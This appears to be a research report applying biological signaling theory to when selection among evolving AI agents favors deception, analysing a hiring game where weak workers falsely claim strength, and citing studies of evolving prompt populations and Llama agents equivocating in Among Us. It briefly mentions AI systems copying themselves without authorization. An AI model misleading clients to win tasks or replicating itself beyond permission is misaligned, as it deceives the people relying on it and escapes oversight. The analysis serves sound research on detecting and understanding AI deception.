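# When evolving AI agents should deceive: predictions from biological signaling theory

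## Signals, selection and the hiring game

Signaling theory is the branch of evolutionary biology that studies communication between individuals whose interests differ. Biologists use it to explain why some animals inform one another reliably while others mislead. Its models assume only that some individuals do something others can perceive, that the others respond, and that individuals that do well leave more descendants. They don't require intentions or even a brain, so they should also apply to AI agents wherever people or programs keep the agents that score best and build the next ones from them. This raises the question of when such selection will favor agents that mislead others.

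### Evolution in a population of agents

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves (selection). Organisms meet these conditions through genes, but text also meets them if something copies it with occasional changes and copies it more often when it works.

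AI agents can inherit instructions, code or weights. Instructions are the system prompt, the standing text that a language model reads before each task. Code is the program around the model, or a program that the model writes. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the usual way of evolving code. A database holds a population of programs with their scores, and the system draws parents from it at random, favoring high scores. A language model then edits one parent (a mutation) or combines the ideas of several (a crossover). Weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. In population-based training, a method from 2017, networks that perform worse receive copies of the weights of better ones.

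In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built about the smallest population of language-model agents that has all three ingredients. Twenty agents ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for submitting an answer. One market fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

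Average accuracy began at 37% in both markets. It rose to 94% in the first market, where mistakes cost money, and fell to 10% in the second, where words cost money. By the end, prompts in the first market contained lines such as "Double-check your calculations", and prompts in the second contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the second market's ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

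As a control, Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which chance alone decided which agents disappeared and which left copies. Accuracy there drifted from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that the model doing the rewording tends to produce more careful prompts even without selection. That tendency may explain some of the rise in the first market. The collapse in the second market went against it, so it is cleaner evidence of selection. No agent in any market knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so the populations changed without any agent working out what the rule rewarded. A population could in principle become deceptive in the same way.

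AI agents can also inherit traits in ways that animals mostly cannot. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three mechanisms in one mathematical model. Under Darwinian evolution, an individual's behavior is fixed at birth and only the mix of individuals changes. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they learned. Under agent-directed evolution, they also generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which coding agents modify their own code, works roughly this way. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest.

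In signaling theory, this probably affects how fast a population changes more than where it ends up. A population is at equilibrium when no variant does better than the common type, whether the variant arose by accident or by design. But a fragile equilibrium may end sooner under a directed search, which may find in a few generations a profitable lie that random copying errors would take thousands to produce. Lo and Zhao warn that when agents evaluate their variants against the wrong target, a wider search only brings them to the wrong behavior sooner. An experimenter who scores agents on jobs won is selecting for winning jobs, even if they hoped to select for something else.

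Researchers disagree about how far such evolution could escape human control. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that they overstate how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they point to AI systems that have already copied themselves without authorization, but grant that this is not yet a consequence of evolution. A laboratory experiment on deception is a breeder scenario by design, so its results do not depend on how close AI is to evolving dangerously in an open environment.

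### Senders, receivers and signals

A *sender* is the agent that gives a signal, and a *receiver* is the agent that acts on it. When a male frog calls and a female approaches him, he is the sender and she is the receiver. A *signal* here is narrower than in ordinary speech: it is a trait or act that evolved because it changes what receivers do. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (2016) adds that the receiver's response must have evolved too. A push is therefore not a signal, because it moves another animal by force, whatever that animal's evolved responses. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, apply the idea to a bird's tail. The tail is not a signal, because it evolved for flight, but its length is one if selection has made it longer than is best for flight because of its effect on onlookers.

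A *cue* is something others can learn from although it did not evolve to inform them. The chemicals in human sweat that attract mosquitoes are a likely example, since people gain nothing from being found. Short answers in the arithmetic market were another cue. Across all the market's agents, those that wrote less were much more often wrong, so a customer could have learned to distrust a short answer. But short answers spread because they saved money, and there were no customers to influence, so they were a cue to bad work and not a signal. A misleading habit in evolving agents may likewise be a by-product of something else, and it takes a further test to show that it spread *because* it misled.

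*Fitness* is success in leaving descendants. In biology it means how well an individual's genes are represented in later generations, and for an AI agent it means the number of copies the agent can expect to leave. In the arithmetic market, each of the five most profitable prompts had a one-in-five chance of becoming the parent of each replacement, and a bankrupt agent's prompt had no chance.

A *strategy* is an inherited rule for what to do in each situation. It is an *evolutionarily stable strategy* if, once it is common, no rare alternative can spread. Driving on the right is stable where everyone does it, because a rare driver who keeps left will collide with others. Driving on the left would be just as stable, so a population can have several stable states, and which one it reaches depends on its history. Under *frequency-dependent selection*, a strategy's success depends on how common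 it is. Bluffed threats win contests while most threats are sincere, but win very few once most are bluffs and rivals have evolved to disregard threats.

### Why there are signals at all

That last example contains the central puzzle of the field. Searcy and Nowicki describe it for contests between animals of equal fighting ability, where the animal more willing to escalate is likely to win. Suppose that every animal displays its true willingness and gives way to a rival that displays more, so both avoid pointless fights. Then a cheat appears that always gives the strongest display, however willing it is to escalate. It wins many contests without a fight, so its descendants multiply. Eventually the display no longer predicts anything, and animals that ignore it do better than animals that give way. Once every animal ignores the display, giving it has no benefit, so it should disappear too.

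The same reasoning applies to courtship. If females prefer males that advertise good quality, low-quality males gain by advertising it too, and the advertisement no longer indicates quality. Yet courtship and threat displays are widespread among animals. Searcy and Nowicki remark that signaling is nowhere more common than in aggressive conflicts, where by this reasoning it should have collapsed.

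Maynard Smith and Harper (2003), in *Animal Signals*, observe that most signals must be reliable, since receivers would otherwise ignore them. A signal is *reliable* to the extent that it predicts the state it is taken to indicate, as a deep croak predicts a large frog. This is true, but it doesn't explain what keeps any particular sender from lying while the others are honest. Earlier researchers often overlooked this problem because they assumed that communication serves the species. Biologists mostly gave up that assumption in the 1960s and 1970s, when they came to think that selection acts chiefly on individuals, so a liar's descendants can multiply even if the species is worse off.

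The first worked-out explanation of reliable signals came from economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, concluded that a diploma tells an employer who cannot see ability something about applicants only if it is easier for the able ones to earn. Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested in *Mate Selection* (1975) that ornaments such as the peacock's train are reliable because they are a burden, an idea now known as the handicap principle. Early genetic models did not support the idea. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs rejected the view of communication as a friendly exchange of information. They argued that senders use signals to manipulate receivers, and that any information a signal carries is likely to be false. Their account explained lying but left it unclear why receivers would respond. In 1990 Alan Grafen published models in which reliable signals are stable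 because stronger signals are a greater burden to low-quality senders, and most biologists took this as a vindication of Zahavi. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reject that reading. In their view Grafen's models are sound but do not describe handicaps, because the honest senders in them invest efficiently, without waste. With István Zachar they have since proposed *A general signalling theory* (2025), which explains honesty by trade-offs.

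### The hiring game

In Spence's example, there are two groups of applicants, worth 1 and 2 each to the employer. A given amount of education costs the less productive group twice as much and makes neither group more productive. The employer pays according to education, sees how the new workers turn out, and revises the pay scale until experience no longer contradicts it. The hiring game keeps the two kinds of worker and the employer who cannot tell them apart, but it replaces the amount of education with a claim that a worker either makes or doesn't, and the wage with a decision to hire or not. Neither side reasons about its interests. Instead, rules that earn more are copied more.

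One round of the game goes as follows.

1. Chance makes a worker *strong*, with probability x, or *weak*, with probability 1 − x. The worker's behavior can depend on which it is. The client cannot see it.
2. The worker either claims to be strong or stays silent. Claiming costs a strong worker c_S and a weak worker c_W, whether or not the job follows. Either cost may be zero.
3. The client, who has observed only the claim or the silence, hires or declines.
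4. The job is worth 1 to the worker, strong or weak. The client gains b from hiring a strong worker and loses d from hiring a weak one. If the client declines, nothing further happens.

| Worker | Act | Worker's payoff if the client hires | Client's payoff if it hires | Worker's payoff if the client declines | Client's payoff if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | claims | 1 − c_S | b | −c_S | 0 |
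| Strong | stays silent | 1 | b | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | claims | 1 − c_W | −d | −c_W | 0 |
| Weak | stays silent | 1 | −d | 0 | 0 |

In this game the worker is the sender, the client is the receiver, and the claim is the signal. Each payoff adds to a baseline fitness that all agents in the same role share, so an agent with a negative payoff leaves fewer copies than it would with a payoff of zero.

Workers inherit a rule for when to claim to be strong, but they don't inherit strength itself. There are four possible rules: claim only when strong, always claim, never claim, or claim only when weak. If workers inherited strength, selection might fill the population with strong workers, leaving clients nothing to find out. An experimenter with language-model agents could separate the two by writing the rule into the system prompt and giving a randomly chosen share x of the workers a tool that the job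 requires. Clients also have four possible rules: hire only those who claim, hire everyone, hire no one, or hire only those who don't claim. Clients evolve in the same way as workers if the experimenter also copies the more successful clients.

The *lie rate*, L, is the share of weak workers who claim to be strong. If all the strong workers claim, then the share of claimants who really are strong is

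x / (x + (1 − x)L).

Among 100 workers with x = 0.4 and L = 0.5, all 40 strong workers claim, and so do 30 of the 60 weak ones. Of these 70 claimants, 57% are strong, and a client who hired them all would get 40b − 30d. If L = 0, every claimant is strong, while if L = 1, 40% are, the same share the client would expect from picking workers at random.

Claims matter most when blind hiring loses money, which happens when xb is smaller than (1 − x)d. When xb is larger, a client can profitably hire everyone and has less reason to listen to claims.

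The game is deliberately simple. Worker and client meet once, as strangers. The client cannot test the worker first or punish a false claim afterwards, and neither side has any stake in the other's payoff. Spence made a similar assumption about reputation because he reasoned that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build one. The table also shows when the two sides' interests conflict. A strong worker and a client both gain from a hire, but a weak worker gains just as much from being hired as a strong one does, while the client loses.

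## What makes a signal deceptive

Any usable definition of deception has to cover a weak worker who wins a job by claiming to be strong. Definitions differ on whether it is still deception if the client expected some of the claims to be false, if the worker claimed to be strong by mistake, or if the worker kept quiet about being weak.

### The definition biologists use

Under Maynard Smith and Harper's definition, a false alarm call is as much a signal as a true one, so biologists need a separate definition of deception. Searcy and Nowicki's has three parts: a receiver perceives a signal from a sender, the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal meant that some state held, and that state does not hold.

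Suppose an animal gives an alarm call when there is no predator, the others flee, and the caller eats the food they leave behind. Animals usually give this call when a predator is near, and fleeing is the right response to a predator, so Searcy and Nowicki infer that the call means "predator" to listeners. The caller has deceived them because it benefited from giving the call when there was no predator. If it had called by mistake and gained nothing, Searcy and Nowicki would classify the false alarm as an *error*. Benefit here means fitness, so nobody has to judge what is good for the animal.

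This definition does not require the receiver to lose. The philosophers Fallis and Lewis defend that omission in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. People tell white lies for the listener's own good, and a listener's loss does not help explain why anyone tells the lie. But the loss does help explain what happens afterwards, because selection works against responding to a signal only when responding harms receivers. It would not stop receivers from responding to harmless lies. In this report, a *deceptive signal* is therefore one that benefits its sender by leading receivers to act against their own interest. A weak fighter's bluff also meets this stricter definition if its rival retreats from food the rival could have won.

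### How much a claim tells the client

In a hypothetical group of 100 workers, 30 are strong and 70 are weak. All the strong workers claim to be strong, and so do 30 of the weak ones. The lie rate is the share of weak workers who claim to be strong, which is 30/70, or 43%. The signal's reliability is the share of claims that are true, which is 30/60, or 50%.

Whether 50% reliability is good enough depends on how much the client stands to gain or lose. In *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception* (2019), Searcy and Nowicki call signals reliable on average if receivers do better by responding to them than by ignoring them, and expect signals to meet this standard at equilibrium. A client who hired all the claimants would get 30b − 30d, compared with 30b − 70d for hiring everyone and 0 for hiring no one. Hiring the claimants is therefore best whenever b is larger than d. A client with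 more to lose than to gain should ignore the same claims and hire no one.

Reliability leaves out how much the client knew already. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), measures the information a signal carries about a state by comparing the state's probability before and after the signal:

information = log₂(probability after the signal / probability before it)

The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A claim raises the probability that a worker is strong from 0.3 to 0.5, so it carries log₂(0.5/0.3) = 0.74 bits for "strong" and log₂(0.5/0.7) = −0.49 bits for "weak". Silence carries 0.51 bits for "weak", since all 40 silent workers are weak.

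To describe the whole population with one number, an experimenter can use *mutual information*, the average amount by which hearing a claim or a silence reduces the client's uncertainty. Before any message, that uncertainty is

−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 = 0.88 bits.

The client's uncertainty is 1 bit after a claim, because the odds are now even, and 0 after a silence. Since 60% of workers claim, the average afterwards is 0.60 bits. Subtracting this from the initial 0.88 bits gives mutual information of 0.28 bits, about a third of what fully honest claims would provide. A claim leaves the client more hopeful but less certain than before, so most of the information comes from the workers who say nothing.

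### Misleading signals

Philosophers call games like the hiring game *sender-receiver games*, and Skyrms defines deception for all of them. A signal contains misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Such a signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and benefit from it at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis read him as measuring both the benefit and the expense by comparison with what each side would have got if the receiver had known the truth.

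A weak worker's claim clearly meets the criteria for deception. It lowers the probability the client assigns to the true state, "weak", from 0.7 to 0.5. The worker gets 1 − c_W, whereas a fully informed client would have given it nothing, and the client gets −d instead of 0. This worker has deceived the client even if the client knows that half the claims are false and is right to listen anyway.

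With more than two states, Skyrms's definition is too broad. Fallis and Lewis illustrate one of his examples with an imaginary species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, in equal numbers. A male does best on land with a terrestrial female and in the water with an amphibious one, but both of those females do best on the beach. If they share one signal and aquatic females use another, a male who receives the shared signal learns only that the female is not aquatic. He takes her to the beach and gets a payoff of 8 instead of the 10 he could have had. Skyrms counts this as deception because the signal raises the probability of the wrong type from 1/3 to 1/2. Fallis and Lewis compare it to lifting one of three cups and finding no ball. The probability rises for both remaining cups, including the wrong one, but nobody has been misled. They conclude that a signal misleads only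 if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

This repair awkwardly excludes a standard example of animal deception. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of *Photinus* females, then eat the *Photinus* males that approach. Once this mimicry is established, a flash indicates that a female is present but doesn't change the odds that she is a mate rather than a predator. By Fallis and Lewis's standard, the flash then no longer misleads. They accepted this conclusion and called the predator sneaky but not deceptive. Their later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, proposes a different account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead.

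Searcy and Nowicki's definition handles both cases better. The male firefly does what would be best if a mate were waiting, but none is. The male on the beach is not acting as if something false were true, because he would choose somewhere else if he knew the female's type, whichever it was. This reasoning has a limit, since a receiver can also hedge in response to a lie. A client who gives a short trial to a weak worker claiming to be strong has lost something, even though a trial would not be the best choice for a worker known to be strong or one known to be weak. This problem doesn't arise in the hiring game, where clients can only hire or decline.

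Fallis and Lewis's example of deception at equilibrium is also doubtful. In it, terrestrial and amphibious females each have their own signal but give the other's 2/9 of the time. An amphibious female who gives the terrestrial signal makes the male's probabilities less accurate. But males go to the beach after either signal, so all parties do exactly as well as they did with the shared signal, and selection does not favor the false one.

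### What the sender's benefit is measured against

Skyrms's comparison with a fully informed receiver also seems to misclassify some signals. Fallis and Lewis construct a game in which a false signal earns its sender 4, the truth would earn 0, and an uninformative signal would earn 12. Skyrms would call the false signal deceptive, yet selection would eliminate it. In another of their games, females have only two signals for three types. A false signal earns 5, the best available alternative earns 2, and full disclosure would earn 10 but is impossible. The false signal spreads, but by Skyrms's standard it is not deceptive, because the sender would have done better if the male had known the truth. Both verdicts look wrong because whether a strategy spreads depends on how it performs against the alternatives that exist in the population. In the hiring game, the right comparison is therefore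 between weak workers who claim and weak workers who stay silent, facing the same clients.

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez objects to judging signals one at a time. He returns to the beach game and works out the arrangement halfway between the females' favorite and the males', in which females average about 7.3 out of 10 and males 9.3. One way to produce this compromise includes a signal that lowers the probability of the true type from 33% to 30%, which is misleading by both Skyrms's standard and Fallis and Lewis's. Martínez finds it awkward to call this manipulation when the overall result is so fair.

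He is right that a system can benefit receivers overall while some of its signals mislead them, and anyone assessing a population of agents should report both facts. Two engineers designing a communication channel together might choose his compromise, but it is not an equilibrium when senders and receivers evolve separately. A female who gave the beach signal more often would do better, so selection would pull the population away from the compromise.

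### Why counting falsehoods does not measure deception

A signal can deceive without being misinformation. The harmless scarlet kingsnake mimics the warning bands of the venomous coral snake. Coral snakes died out in the Sandhills of North Carolina around 1960, but the bands kept deterring predators there, and the kingsnakes came to resemble coral snakes even more closely. *Problems for Predictive Information* (2020) points out that bands in that region now lower the probability that a snake is venomous. By Skyrms's definition, they stopped being misinformation when the coral snakes disappeared, although they still protect kingsnakes by frightening predators away from a safe meal.

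It seems better to say that the bands have been deceptive all along. Predators avoid them because doing so was beneficial when some banded snakes were venomous, and that history determines what the bands mean to a predator. Searcy and Nowicki's account needs the same amendment, because it infers meaning partly from how senders usually use a signal, and no venomous snake in the Sandhills has these bands any more.

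The same thing can happen in the hiring game if workers evolve faster than clients. The table shows 100 workers, 30 of them strong, with b = 2 and d = 1. All the strong workers claim, except in the last row.

| Who claims falsely | Whom clients hire | False claims | Share of claims that are true | Mutual information | Weak workers hired | Clients' total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | Claimants | 0 | 100% | 0.88 bits | 0 | 60 |
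| 30 weak workers | Claimants | 30 | 50% | 0.28 bits | 30 | 30 |
| 30 weak workers | No one | 30 | 50% | 0.28 bits | 0 | 0 |
| All 70 weak workers | Claimants | 70 | 30% | 0 | 70 | −10 |
| All 70 weak workers | No one | 70 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 70 weak workers, while the strong stay silent | Silent workers | 70 | 0% | 0.88 bits | 0 | 60 |

When everyone claims and clients still hire claimants, claims carry no information and deception is at its peak. If clients then stop hiring, the number of false claims stays the same but nobody is deceived. In the last row, every claim is literally false, but clients can tell the two kinds of worker apart perfectly because a claim now means "weak". That arrangement would not last, since a weak worker would gain by keeping quiet, but it shows that a claim's literal meaning is a poor guide to its effect.

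Mutual information between strength and claims also doesn't show whether clients use the claims. Martínez instead calculates it between states and *acts*. With 30 false claims, this is also 0.28 bits if clients hire the claimants, but zero if they hire no one. The most direct measure of deception in the hiring game is the number of weak workers who win jobs because they claimed to be strong.

Language models can also mislead without saying anything false. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of the model Llama 3.2 play every role in 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which a few secret impostors try to eliminate the other players and talk their way out of suspicion at meetings. Another model, Gemini, labelled 91.2% of the utterances it judged deceptive as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal statements such as having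 been "near Storage earlier". It labelled 2.2% as outright falsehoods and 0.7% as concealment.

But a count of evasive statements may instead overstate the amount of deception. Milkowski and Weninger found that none of the three kinds of deception predicted who won. Their categories describe the form of a statement, and under the functional definition, an evasive answer that gains its speaker nothing is not a deceptive signal.

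### Error, noise, exaggeration and silence

A language model that misstates the date of a battle when nothing depends on the answer has made an error in Searcy and Nowicki's sense. So has a weak worker that misreads its list of tools and reports one it doesn't have. But if the mistake wins the worker a job, the prompt that made it prone to such mistakes leaves more copies. After some generations, workers would be making the same false statement *because* of its effect on clients, and the error would have become a deceptive signal.

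*Noise* is damage to a signal that occurs whether or not anyone gains from it, such as wind drowning out a call. If a faulty message system sent claims from 30 weak workers who had stayed silent, reliability would be 50% and mutual information 0.28 bits, the same as with 30 liars, so these measures do not distinguish noise from deception. An experimenter could distinguish them by running other populations in which clients never see the claims. If false claims became just as common there, the clients' response could not be causing their spread.

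*Exaggeration* deceives only to the extent that receivers fail to discount it. If every worker overstated its skill by a tenth and every client corrected for it, no client would be misled. In *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*, Pisanski and Reby (2021) tested how fully listeners discount exaggeration in voices. They recorded 20 men and 20 women speaking vowels normally, then trying to sound larger and smaller, and asked 97 listeners to estimate each speaker's height. Listeners overestimated the height of men who were trying to sound large by 3.4 cm on average, and of women by 1.9 cm. A second group of 98 listeners first judged whether each voice was faked, then estimated height, and their bias was about half as large. Listeners therefore discount exaggeration only partly, even when they are looking for it.

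The exaggerated voices still carried information about height. Height estimates tracked men's true heights about as well when the men exaggerated (a correlation of 0.48) as when they spoke normally (0.44). Pisanski and Reby point out that exaggeration therefore matters more to some receivers than to others. A woman choosing among men who all exaggerate can still rank them. But a man deciding whether to fight one of them has to compare the rival with himself, and may give way to someone he could have beaten.

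*Withholding* is harder to classify. Some biologists consider an animal deceptive if it stays silent near food when its species would normally call, and benefits from doing so. Searcy and Nowicki disagree. If the convention is to call only after finding more food than one can eat, an animal that finds a small amount and stays silent has followed the convention. Others would benefit from knowing about the food, but the silence gives them no false information.

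Whether silence is deceptive depends on how receivers treat it. If animals call whenever they find food, others may evolve to take silence as evidence that there is none, and walk past places they would otherwise have searched. An animal that stands quietly over food then misleads them just as a false call would. If they would have walked past anyway, its silence only leaves them uninformed. In the hiring game with 30 liars, only weak workers are silent, so their silence hides nothing. If no one made a claim, silence would be uninformative. Clients who could profit from hiring blindly would then hire some weak workers, but no signal would have led them to it.

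Some philosophers would not require a signal for deception. In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) define deception as a trait whose function is to produce a false representation in another organism by partly copying something else. This definition includes a gecko that looks like bark. It requires that receivers represent the world, at least minimally, whereas the functional definition requires only that they respond. Similarly, an AI worker could deceive without saying it is strong. If it formatted its files the way well-equipped workers do, and that habit spread because it misled clients, the habit would be a deceptive signal too.

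### What intention adds

Philosophers traditionally define deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to have a false belief. Intention in this definition, like benefit to the signaler in the biological one, explains why the receiver's mistake is no accident. Searcy and Nowicki consider mental states largely irrelevant to how selection shapes signals, because a false alarm has the same harms and benefits whether or not the caller has a belief about what others believe.

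Selection among language-model agents works the same way. One worker's prompt might read "Always describe yourself as fully equipped", while another worker might be prompted to work out what the client wants to hear. When weak, the first lies without any plan, and the second may reason its way to the same lie. If both win the job at the same cost, they leave the same number of copies. Milkowski and Weninger similarly argue that training can reward plausible vagueness even when the model has no intent to mislead.

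The two workers would behave differently if circumstances changed. If clients began to ask which tools a worker had, the first might keep repeating its line while the second invented a convincing list. An agent that plans can deceive in situations its ancestors never met, so a new lie can appear after less selection. Its written reasoning may also help an experimenter predict what it will do next.

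Behavior alone seldom shows which kind of agent one is dealing with. *After 150 years of watching* (Abdai and Miklósi, 2022) discusses a test in which an animal must follow a person who saw where food was hidden rather than one who is guessing. People who took the test described at least three ways of solving it, from thinking about what the other person knew to noticing which way a head turned. An experimenter who wants to know whether agents *intend* to deceive therefore needs evidence beyond the claims the agents make. But to find out whether selection favors deception, the experimenter only needs to record which agents claimed to be strong, which were strong, which the clients hired and which left copies.

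## Shared and conflicting interests

A weak worker in the hiring game has a reason to lie because it gains from being hired, while the client loses by hiring it. Suppose we changed one payoff, so that a weak worker that was hired failed at the job and lost 1. Worker and client would then both want the worker hired if it is strong and not hired if it is weak. Claims could be honest even if they were free and unchecked. If clients hired every worker that claimed to be strong, a weak worker would get −1 by claiming and 0 by staying silent, so selection would remove the lie without any effort from the client.

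### When both sides want the same outcome

The philosopher David Lewis analyzed such games in the 1960s. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes his model as one in which only the sender knows the state of the world, only the receiver can act on it, and the receiver's action affects both. Lewis assumed the two choose their rules rationally. Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning.

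If the sender and receiver rank the possible acts in the same order in every state, they do best with a *signaling system*, in which the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver answers each signal with the best act for that state. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) point out in *Communication and Common Interest* that both sides then get their highest possible payoff, so neither can gain by changing its rule.

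Either signal can indicate either state. With the altered payoff, the hiring game has two signaling systems. In one, only strong workers make the claim. In the other, only weak workers make it, and clients hire the workers who stay silent. If making the claim does not itself change a worker's payoff, both systems yield the same payoffs.

Claims can become informative without anyone planning it. Suppose workers claim at random, but strong ones happen to claim slightly more often. Clients who hire claimants then earn slightly more than other clients and leave more copies. As these clients become common, strong workers gain more by claiming and weak ones by keeping quiet, which makes claims even more informative. Biologists usually model this process with the *replicator dynamics*, in which a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. According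 to *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, the same equations can describe individuals imitating successful strategies or, as a limiting case, learning by reinforcement, so the argument doesn't depend much on whether agents inherit their rules or learn them. Informative claims aren't certain to emerge, however, because workers have no reason to make their claims informative while clients ignore them.

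### What free messages can convey when interests conflict

In the original hiring game, the interests of worker and client conflict only when the worker is weak. Even so, free claims carry no information at equilibrium. If clients hired workers who claimed to be strong more often than silent ones, every worker would do better by making the claim. Once they all make it, clients can't use it to tell strong workers from weak ones. This is a *pooling equilibrium*, a stable state in which all senders behave alike. Clients then hire everyone if blind hiring is profitable and no one otherwise.

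Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated random games with three states, three signals and three acts to study how often free signals work. They scored common interest from 0, where sender and receiver rank the acts in opposite orders in every state, to 1, where their rankings always match. At each level, they searched 1,500 games for an equilibrium in which the receiver uses informative signals. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest.

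A few games had an informative equilibrium even when common interest was 0. In one example, an act in the first state is worth 5 to both sides, but the receiver would rather choose another act worth 6 to itself and nothing to the sender. The sender sometimes gives the same signal in the second state, where that other act would earn the receiver nothing. Because the receiver can't tell from this signal which state it is in, the act worth 5 to both sides is its safer choice. Signals in this game convey 0.67 bits out of a possible 1.58, though the equilibrium is fragile.

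The hiring game allows no such compromise. A worker wants to be hired whatever its strength, and the client can only hire or decline. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez use the term *contingency of payoff* for how much an agent's ranking of the acts changes from one state to another, and they treat it as a separate property of a game. For workers it is zero, so a free claim conveys nothing, even though the two sides agree on the best act in half the states.

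Free messages can pass on more information when what the sender wants depends on the state. Suppose that workers' skill ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and clients want to give each worker a job whose difficulty matches its skill. Harder jobs pay more, so every worker would like a job 0.12 harder than the one that matches its skill. If clients believed exact claims, workers would overstate their skill by 0.12. Clients would then do better by subtracting 0.12, workers would do better by overstating further, and precise claims would never become stable.

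Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that at equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the state. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, work out the intervals for the case where each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. With a bias of 0.12, there can be two intervals: workers with skill below 0.26 say "low" and the rest say "high". Clients respond with a job whose difficulty is the middle of the reported interval, 0.13 for "low" and 0.63 for "high". A worker with skill 0.26 would like a job of difficulty 0.38, halfway between those two, so it has no preference between them. Less skilled workers prefer the easier job and more skilled workers prefer the harder one, so no worker gains by lying.

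Each interval has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, so a larger bias allows fewer intervals. A bias of 0.01 allows seven, 0.04 allows four and 0.08 allows three. At 0.25 or above there is only one interval, so messages convey no information. Because the intervals widen toward the top, low claims are more precise than high ones.

Less informative equilibria exist too, including one where nobody listens, so it isn't obvious which one evolution will reach. Krieger (2023), in *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*, simulated separate populations of speakers and listeners with three states, three words and five possible responses. Every population began with a different word for each state. After 1,000 generations, speakers still tended to use all three words when the response they wanted averaged less than a sixth of the scale above the one that suited listeners.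 Gaps between a sixth and a third tended to leave two words, and larger gaps left one. Populations usually ended up with about the most informative language the theory allows, although starting with a fully informative one may have helped.

In these simulations, words lost their information because speakers exaggerated. Speakers began to use the strongest word for milder states, and listeners came to respond to it less. But when Krieger introduced a new word every 500 generations, and listeners at first took it in its most extreme sense, speakers kept using all the available words. Language-model agents can invent a new boast at any time, so their exaggerations may keep working on skeptical receivers for longer than those of animals with a fixed set of signals.

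Earlier neural networks also made little use of free messages when their interests diverged. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes agents that could coordinate through messages or concrete proposals. When each agent learned to maximize its own reward, the agents coordinated only through the proposals.

### Relatedness in the hiring game

Kinship can make free claims honest without changing anyone's payoff. If the client carries the same inherited rule as the worker, a lie that harms the client also harms a copy of the rule that produced the lie. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection therefore also depends on a behavior's effects on relatives, each weighted by relatedness, r.

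Suppose clients hire everyone who claims. A weak worker who claims gets 1 − c_W, and the client loses d. Selection gives the client's loss the weight r, so the lie is worth 1 − c_W − r·d in total. Silence is worth 0, because the client declines. Weak workers therefore lie when

1 − r·d > c_W.

Lying stops when r exceeds (1 − c_W)/d. If claims take nothing from the worker (c_W = 0) and d = 3, the net benefit of lying is 1 − 3r, so lying stops once r passes 1/3. If d = 1 instead, the worker gains exactly what the client loses, and the net benefit is 1 − r. Selection then favors lying at every r below 1, because the client's loss counts for less than the worker's equal gain.

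| Client's loss from a weak worker (d) | Lying stops above this r if c_W = 0 | Lying stops above this r if c_W = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | never |
| 1 | never | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

If clients hire only some of the workers who make a claim, the worker's gain and the client's loss shrink in the same proportion. So if workers lose nothing by making a claim, the threshold stays the same as long as clients sometimes believe them.

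Kinship usually affects the client's interests as well as the worker's. A client who hires a weak relative loses d, but the worker's gain adds r to the client's own fitness, so the client should knowingly hire a weak worker if r is larger than d. When claims are free, the two sides therefore disagree about a weak worker only if d lies between r and 1/r. Strangers (r = 0) disagree at every positive value of d, relatives with r = 1/2 disagree when d is between 1/2 and 2, and those with r = 1 never disagree.

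Among AI agents, relatedness depends on which agents interact. Suppose each agent's prompt contains a rule for working and a rule for hiring. If an experimenter pairs a fraction of workers with clients that have a copy of the worker's prompt, and pairs the rest at random in a large population, relatedness (r) equals that fraction. Running every agent on the same underlying model does not make them related in this sense, because selection acts only on the differences between them.

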